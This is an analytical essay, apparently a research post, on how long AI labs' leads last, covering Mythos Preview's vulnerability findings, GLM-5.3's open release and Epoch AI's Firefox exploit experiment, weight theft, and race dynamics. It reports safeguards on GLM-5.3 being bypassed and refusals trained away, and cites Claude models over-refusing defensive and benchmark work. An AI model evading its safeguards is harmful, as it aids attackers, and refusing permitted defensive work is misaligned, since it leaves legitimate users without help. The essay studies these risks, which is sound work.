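If the unchecked flaws prove real at the same rate as the checked ones, the projects had nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched about 2% of them. Anthropic says it had reported many only recently and that its count misses some fixes. But flaws had also become easy to find, and progress was limited by how fast people could deal with them. Anthropic says several maintainers, who are often volunteers, were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

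In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier finds the small number of patches suspicious and objects that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic had good reason to do so, since details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but outsiders had to take most of the 10,000 flaws on trust. Schneier also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

Evidence Epoch AI gathered in June partly supports him on that point. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may reflect spending more than the models' skill. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software. Epoch AI did find a large advance in building exploits, with the model about seven months ahead of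 the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months).

Restricting the model therefore kept a new attack capability from criminals for a while. Defenders could probably have found many of the flaws earlier with public models if someone had paid for the search.

### GLM-5.3 closes the window

On August 14, Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners would test the model during that time while Z.AI strengthened its safeguards, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.AI then published the weights under a license with almost no restrictions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models best at building exploits.

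The first Glasswing partners had a head start of a little under five months. About 150 more organizations, which Anthropic invited in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), had less than three. That is short by the software industry's standards, since someone who discovers a flaw conventionally waits 90 days before making it public so that its owner can fix it and users can update. A maintainer who learned of a flaw in June could be on schedule and still be working on the fix when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

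Z.AI's safeguards were weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, all of which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The exact percentage matters little, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

### What was still exposed in October

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe an experiment in which Epoch AI played an unsophisticated attacker using GLM-5.3. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, using only information available when each version came out. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by opening the attacker's web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power. The fastest took 12 hours, and none took more than two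 days. None of the companies hosting the model, including Z.AI, blocked the work.

Mozilla had spent the spring fixing Firefox with Mythos Preview, which should have made it one of the best-prepared targets, but the attacks used flaws that Mozilla had only just fixed in its public code, before the fixes reached users. Software always has some flaws in this state, and a company that fixes more flaws has more fixes to deliver. Anthropic had already reported that Mythos Preview could build working exploits for 8 of 18 recently patched Firefox flaws. Firefox also still had older flaws that nobody had disclosed. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 of them, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

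The $1,000 price excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment and running early trials. A criminal would have to pay for some of this too, but only once. Firefox now has a new version every week, so even someone who spent the full $100,000 on preparation would pay an average of about $3,000 per version over the first year. A ransomware gang could easily afford that, though a bored teenager could not.

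Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on those. Ament and colleagues find this only slightly reassuring, since better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might succeed. They suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were then due in early November, might be better at this. Still, the same model had very different results against two browsers that serve the same purpose and are both updated weekly, so good defenses evidently help.

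The team reported a flaw that had helped the recent attacks, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them sooner, since a weekly update is too slow against an attack that takes two days to build.

### Did the delay prevent anything?

Nathan Lambert doubts that the delay prevented much misuse. About a month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3, he saw little public sign of harm and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends.

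This comparison leaves out the months defenders spent working with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 came out. A leak in April, by contrast, would have come while all 271 flaws were still in Firefox. A quiet September is equally consistent with such models being less dangerous than people feared and with the preparation having worked.

The quiet also didn't last. In September, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a service companies use to store their code, one day after it became public (Arghire, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, 2026). In October, news of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, leaked before fixes were ready (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). So many serious flaws came to light that people began to talk of a "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that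 he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for the expensive period ahead.

A surge in newly disclosed flaws is hard to interpret, because defenders who use AI well would also cause one. It also doesn't show how many of the attacks involved an open-weight model. The GitLab case is better evidence about delay. An organization that needs a month to install a fix was exposed for about 29 days, and a few months' warning about AI hacking would have helped it only if it had used that time to get faster at installing fixes.

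### Open models in the hands of defenders

Publishing a model also helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after Claude had refused much of the work. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A column in Lawfare goes further, calling the effort to keep such models from bad actors unwinnable. It argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk.

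Open models make some defensive work much cheaper. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* describes a test on one common type of web flaw. GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored only about 24% on a measure that counts missed flaws and false alarms, but GLM-5.3 cost $0.15 per real flaw found, compared with $1.04 for Opus 4.8. The older GLM-5.2 scored 27%, so the training that made GLM-5.3 much better at building exploits doesn't seem to have made it better at finding this type of flaw.

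SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, opposes publishing models with dangerous skills. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in SaferAI's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

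Papadatos's argument is stronger for organizations like hospitals. A free model mostly helps defenders find flaws, which was already the easy part in May. It can also help fix them, but mainly for organizations that control their own code. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own software. A hospital mostly runs software and devices that other companies made, so it has to wait for their fixes and then for a safe moment to install them. Delangue's argument is stronger for a company like his own, whose engineers can start using a new model the same day.

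Besides gaining skill from an open model, criminals can run it privately, with no company watching, and use it at every stage of a break-in, as Saxe emphasizes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. By that account, the delay that mattered most for ordinary crime ended in June, and guarding Mythos could not have extended it.

### Where defense is slow

The value of a delay depends on how fast the defense works. Suppose defenders fix a constant share of the remaining weak points each month, so that it always takes them the same time, h months, to halve the number. After a delay of L months, the share still open is:

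share left = 2^(−L/h)

| Time to fix half of the weak points | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 3 years | 93% | 87% |

The speeds are invented, and the formula ignores new flaws, which Epoch AI's experiment showed to be a serious omission. In this formula, lengthening the delay from four months to seven lets defenders of middling speed close another 18% of the weak points, but the fastest and the slowest close only another 5% or 6%, because the fastest have nearly finished by then and the slowest have barely started. A browser maker is among the fastest, and a hospital is probably among the slowest.

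Many defenses against biological attack take a long time to put in place too. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases, and developing a universal flu vaccine. A government could stockpile masks in a few months, but a new kind of vaccine takes years. The time available to prepare may also have started running some time ago. OpenAI had already reported that its Deep Research models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats, and Toner concluded that preparations should start at once. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, which is the closest thing to a measured lag for biology but is too vague to plan around.

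Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that a six-month lead leaves time to warn about and prepare for AI systems that might try to take over. He is more cynical about misuse by people. He thinks the public hates paying to prevent a disaster and overreacts once one begins, so he expects governments to do little until the first serious harm and then clamp down hard. He finds this bearable for hacking, because he expects that criminals would do billions of dollars of damage but governments would step in long before the internet collapsed.

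He makes a similar argument about biological weapons. Terrorists have been bad at using them, and the median attack listed on Wikipedia killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would come first and serve as a warning.

Alexander concedes that attacks may be too rare for this to work. Suppose serious attempts happen at random, once every three years on average. If AI takes five years to go from doubling the danger to multiplying it a thousandfold, there is about a one in five chance that no attempt happens in between. If AI takes only one year, the chance is about seven in ten. He thinks AI would also make attempts more frequent, which would make a warning more likely.

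Alexander's argument has a second weakness, which matters more for open weights. After a first attack, a government can order a company to shut down a closed model, but it can't recall files that people have already downloaded. A ban would stop only later, stronger models. His approach is safe only if the model behind the first small attack couldn't also support a much larger one. That seems a reasonable assumption for hacking, because software makers can keep patching. But defenses against biological attacks may take years, so a few months' delay does little on its own, and a government that waits for the first attack wastes those months.

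### When the model is stolen

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it published the weights, which gave defenders public notice that their lead was ending. By the end of October, CAISI, Anthropic and Epoch AI had all tested how dangerous the model was. A thief would give no such notice. If someone had copied Mythos Preview's weights on April 7, the Glasswing partners would have believed they were months ahead of attackers when they had no lead at all, and they would have kept working to the usual 90-day schedule. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* describes the worst case as attackers getting such a model first, since they could find flaws and combine them before anyone had begun to repair them.

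Anthropic might not have noticed for some time, because a copy running on someone else's machines produces no traffic for it to see. The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission had access for several weeks before the company found out, even though they were using its own servers.

A secret theft puts the model in fewer hands than publication would. One group can attack only so many targets, and a spy agency that wants to keep its advantage would probably use the model sparingly. But it could also use the model to find software flaws and save them for later. A flaw found in April, or a backdoor planted in a network in May, still works in December if nobody else has found and removed it. The thief can then keep an advantage even after an equally good open-weight model is released.

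A lab that discovers a theft quickly can undo part of the damage, because it has the same model as the thief. It can test what the thief can now do and warn the makers of the most exposed software that their deadline has passed. So alarms that reliably detect the copying of weights would be worth having even at a lab that can't keep out a determined state, provided the lab is willing to admit the theft.

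## Does protecting a few months slow the AI race or feed it?

Weight security may also change how hard developers compete. Some people who work on AI risk expect better security to slow the race, because a leader whose models nobody can steal has time to be careful. Others expect it to speed the race up, because it makes a lead more valuable. Both arguments depend on how long the lead lasts, so a lead of a few months weakens both.

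### Time to be careful

Ladish and Heim make an early case for security in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. They expect states to hack companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. They argue that good security would make it harder for incautious developers to build AGI with stolen technology and would ease the pressure on careful developers to hurry.

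In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safe, but that a lead of one to two months would leave no margin. He worries most about China stealing a model that can automate AI research just as such research is about to take off.

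By Aschenbrenner's standard, American labs already have too little time, even without any such theft. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Aschenbrenner expected the labs to be years ahead if they kept their algorithmic secrets, so he could reply that they have been leaking their methods. If so, protecting the weights alone wouldn't give them the lead he wants.

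Some experimental evidence suggests that a lead makes people more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Security that preserves a lead may therefore make the leader more careful and the follower less careful.

### A lead worth racing for

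The first argument against security is that it gives each side more reason to try to win the race. If the loser can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less of a disaster. Better security makes that theft harder, so winning is worth more and losing is worse.

In *Hot Take*, Peter Jordan compares two extreme worlds. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, and AGI would come only from a group willing to pay for it as philanthropy. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be huge. The real world is somewhere in between, and Jordan suspects that each step toward perfect security makes racing more attractive. He leaves misuse out of the argument and accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse.

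*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that countries should expect less from racing, partly because weak security could let a rival steal the weights or wipe out much of the lead with a less ambitious operation. If stealing from labs became impossible, that reason for restraint would disappear.

Strong security could even provoke an attack under the assumptions of *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). Katzke and Futerman assume that the first state to build superintelligence could overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. A rival that couldn't keep pace might therefore bomb or hack data centers and chip factories before the project was finished. It would have less reason to attack if successful spying helped convince it that it could still win. But this argument requires a sudden leap in military power. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up by running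 their own projects.

Open-weight models also keep rivals close to the frontier without any spying. As long as these models stay a few months behind, rivals can still hope to catch up, even if labs secure their weights perfectly.

### A two-month pause

Suppose a lab is four months ahead of the best open-weight model and two months ahead of its nearest closed rival. If it pauses work on its models, the rival catches up after two months and the open-weight developers after four. Better weight security doesn't change either date, because both competitors train their own models. If security is so poor that the rival steals the lab's best model immediately, the lab can't pause at all without losing first place, so security protects at most a two-month pause.

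The lab could also slow down instead of stopping, which makes the lead last longer:

| Leader's pace | How long a two-month lead lasts | How long a four-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 2 months | 4 months |
| Half speed | 4 months | 8 months |
| 90% speed | 20 months | 40 months |

Strict security can use up the lead in the same way. Aschenbrenner considers measures that slow a lab's research by 10%, as in the last row. They would hurt a lab that adopted them alone, so he wants every American lab to accept the same slowdown.

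*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), offers a way to estimate how much caution a short lead allows. It models the period in which AI takes over AI research. Each lab starts with 50% of its computing power in research that makes models more capable and 5% in safety research, and at that pace the period lasts 18 months. Halving the 50% share delays a lab by only about four months, because its total computing power keeps growing and extra computing power has diminishing returns. By the same formula, cutting the share to about 35% would cause a two-month delay, so a lab with a two-month lead could make that cut without falling behind. It could move the freed computing power to safety research, raising that share from 5% to about 20%.

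But a lab that slows down alone does little to reduce the danger from its competitors. Gan's main scenario assumes three equal labs and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If all three labs halved their capability research and did no extra safety work, the chance would fall to 66%. If only one lab did this, it would fall to about 72%. Gan finds that even if one lab cut this research almost to zero, the chance would fall only 27% as much as if all three did.

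A leading lab may also choose not to use its lead to be more cautious. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic once promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic still makes some commitments that apply only if it can be confident its competitors are doing the same. It also held Mythos Preview back from the public in April, but a lab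 can keep developing while it delays a release.

### What a few months are worth to the winner

Gan's labs race mainly because they compete for a prize, which is commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. For a lab that is ahead of two equal rivals, this gives:

| Head start | Odds against each rival | Chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|
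| None | 1.00 | 33% |
| 2 months | 1.16 | 37% |
| 4 months | 1.35 | 40% |
| 7 months | 1.69 | 46% |
| 12 months | 2.46 | 55% |

If free models made every month of lead beyond the fourth worthless, a lab could gain at most seven percentage points by getting ahead, compared with 22 for a lead of a year. A short lag therefore reduces the incentive to race but doesn't remove it, because the first four months count as much as they did before. Closed labs that are only two months apart are within that limit, so each can still gain by overtaking the other.

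These percentages are only illustrative, because Gan set the value of a head start so that three labs would choose to put half their computing power into capability research, rather than measuring it. The results are very sensitive to that value. If a head start were half as decisive, the labs would put in only 8%, and the period would last 29 months. If it were twice as decisive, they would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the period would last less than 15 months. Jordan's worry is therefore serious if better security makes a lead much more decisive.

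The model also includes a case like Jordan's world without security, in which every lab publishes its findings at once. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the risk that its research added. The labs would slow down as much as under a common rule, and the period would last 69 months. Theft is a poor substitute because it is secret, usually goes one way and helps only those who can break in. Open-weight releases are closer to full publication, but they come with a delay, which brings back some of the competition, and they leave out most of developers' private research.

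Jordan thinks states could almost certainly steal models from the leading labs, which should make investors reluctant to pay for them. He noticed that this doesn't fit well with OpenAI having just raised $40 billion. A likely explanation is that a theft would take little of what the investors are paying for. The lab would keep its customers, its chips and its ability to build the next model, and, as Banerjee argued, a thief would struggle to make money by selling access to the stolen one. Investors also know that open-weight developers will publish something similar within months. If that doesn't put them off, the risk of a secret theft probably doesn't either, so removing that risk probably wouldn't bring much new money into the race.

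Governments may see theft differently from companies. A model gives the United States much less military advantage over China if China has it too, even if no customer ever hears about the theft. Jordan's argument is therefore stronger for a race between states than for one between companies.

### Whom can security keep out?

Weight security limits the number of developers at the frontier only if theft would add new ones. Many developers are already close to it without stolen weights, as far as anyone knows. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put six companies in the top tier of a March 2026 ranking based on people's votes. Anthropic led with an Elo rating of 1,503. Google, OpenAI and xAI were within 22 points of it, while Alibaba was 54 points behind and DeepSeek 79. By the standard Elo formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to DeepSeek's only about 61% of the time. Votes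 don't directly measure skill at long tasks, where open-weight models are weaker, but the ranking also predates the strong models that Moonshot and Z.AI released later in the year. Security can't remove any of these companies from the race, and several of them publish their weights.

In Gan's main model, the number of labs matters most when it is small. Two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four or five put in the maximum of 95%. Keeping out a third lab would therefore slow the race a great deal, but keeping out a fifth would change nothing. In another version, where every new lab brings its own danger, total risk keeps rising up to five labs, the largest number Gan covers. So keeping out another developer might still help, but it is too late for security to limit the race to two or three labs.

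Most thieves wouldn't become AI developers. A criminal group that can run a stolen model still can't train a better one, so the leading labs don't need to hurry to stay ahead of it.

The thieves most likely to add to the race are governments or companies that have plenty of chips but whose own models are far behind. Stolen weights would bring them to the frontier at once, whereas an open-weight model brings them to within a few months of it, so security keeps them a few months behind but doesn't keep them out of the race. The difference between running and training a model would matter less if the model could do AI research by itself, because anyone with enough chips to run many copies could try to build the next one.

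### When very strong security arrives

Two users debated this possibility on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. tlevin, who works for a funder of AI policy projects, proposed two basic requirements for models that could dramatically speed up research: the public should know they exist, and nobody should be able to steal them. habryka wasn't sure that stopping theft would help, because a country that can't steal its rival's model also can't check how good it is, and may race because it fears the worst. habryka guessed that it would be best if the major powers had access to each other's models.

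Another participant replied that the question is when very strong security arrives, not whether there is any. In their example, a lab with weak security builds a commercial model that makes AI research ten times as fast, and China steals it immediately. The US government then secures the lab, but China's research is now much faster too, so the United States races to stay ahead. Earlier security would have given the United States a larger lead and a stronger negotiating position. Instead, security comes too late to prevent the theft and then protects the models that both sides are racing to build.

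tlevin gave a more detailed example. Country X has a model that can automate 90% of AI research, and at full speed it would reach superintelligence in eight months. Country Y has a fifth of X's computing power. With the same model, Y would probably need 40 months, but X can't rule out that Y would need only five. Without X's model, Y would take at least 12 months to build a similar one, so X could count on 17 months for work that takes eight.

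That estimate leaves out open-weight models. If a free model as good as X's appeared after four months, Y could start then:

| How Y gets the model | Earliest that Y could finish | X's spare time |
|---|---|---|
| Steals it at once | 5 months | None (3 months too late) |
| Downloads an equal after 4 months | 9 months | 1 month |
| Downloads an equal after 7 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Builds its own after 12 months | 17 months | 9 months |

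A four-month lag leaves only one of the nine spare months that tlevin expected security to protect. Security still matters, because without it X couldn't be sure of finishing first even at full speed. The lag might also be longer for X's model, since X would probably keep it unreleased and open-weight developers might not release one as capable.

habryka doubted that security this strong would exist in time, because almost nothing built with modern computers can keep out a determined state. The present schedule supports that doubt, since Anthropic's major hardening isn't due until July 2027 and AI already seems to be speeding up the company's research. Anthropic recommends that developers have security of roughly SL4 once AI can replace their researchers or has helped to double the pace of progress.

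The participant who raised the question of timing doubted that a lab would stop to build the security when it needed it, and thought the pause would come too early, before the lab had a model powerful enough to make good use of the time. Aschenbrenner warns that this kind of security takes years to build. A lab that starts late would have to continue without it or wait and risk its lead.

habryka's point about checking a rival's progress applies even if the security works. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of AI races, assumes that competitors see a lab's internal progress only after a delay. In work of this kind, Gan notes, hidden capabilities make it harder for competitors to keep to a slower pace. tlevin suggested letting rivals test each other's models through an API, but habryka replied that they couldn't easily tell whether they were testing the best one.

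Inspection could solve part of this problem without giving anyone a copy of the weights. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, in which companies would be open about "everything but the model weights". Anthropic goes further and says that developers bound by a credible safety regime wouldn't need to guard their weights against each other. Security would then mainly need to keep out parties that hadn't joined.

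### Enough to race for, too little to pause

The worst outcome for security would be a lead that is secure enough to be worth racing for but too short to leave time for caution. That would require a lead of a few months to be very valuable. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that if capability rises steeply enough, a small lead can quickly become an overwhelming advantage. That isn't the case in today's commercial race, where labs overtake each other every few months, but it could be once AI does most of the research.

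For security to feed the race, the competitors would also have to believe it works. A government that expects its rival to steal every model has little extra reason to race to build one. No government has good reason to think today's labs are secure enough to prevent such theft, so security can hardly be driving competition between the United States and China.

Finally, the leader would need a close competitor and no reliable way to agree with it on slowing down. Both are true now. The middle case is therefore most likely if very strong security and automated research arrive together, before countries have an agreement they can verify. With a four-month lag, country X in tlevin's example would be in this position, with a decisive lead to protect and only one month to spare.
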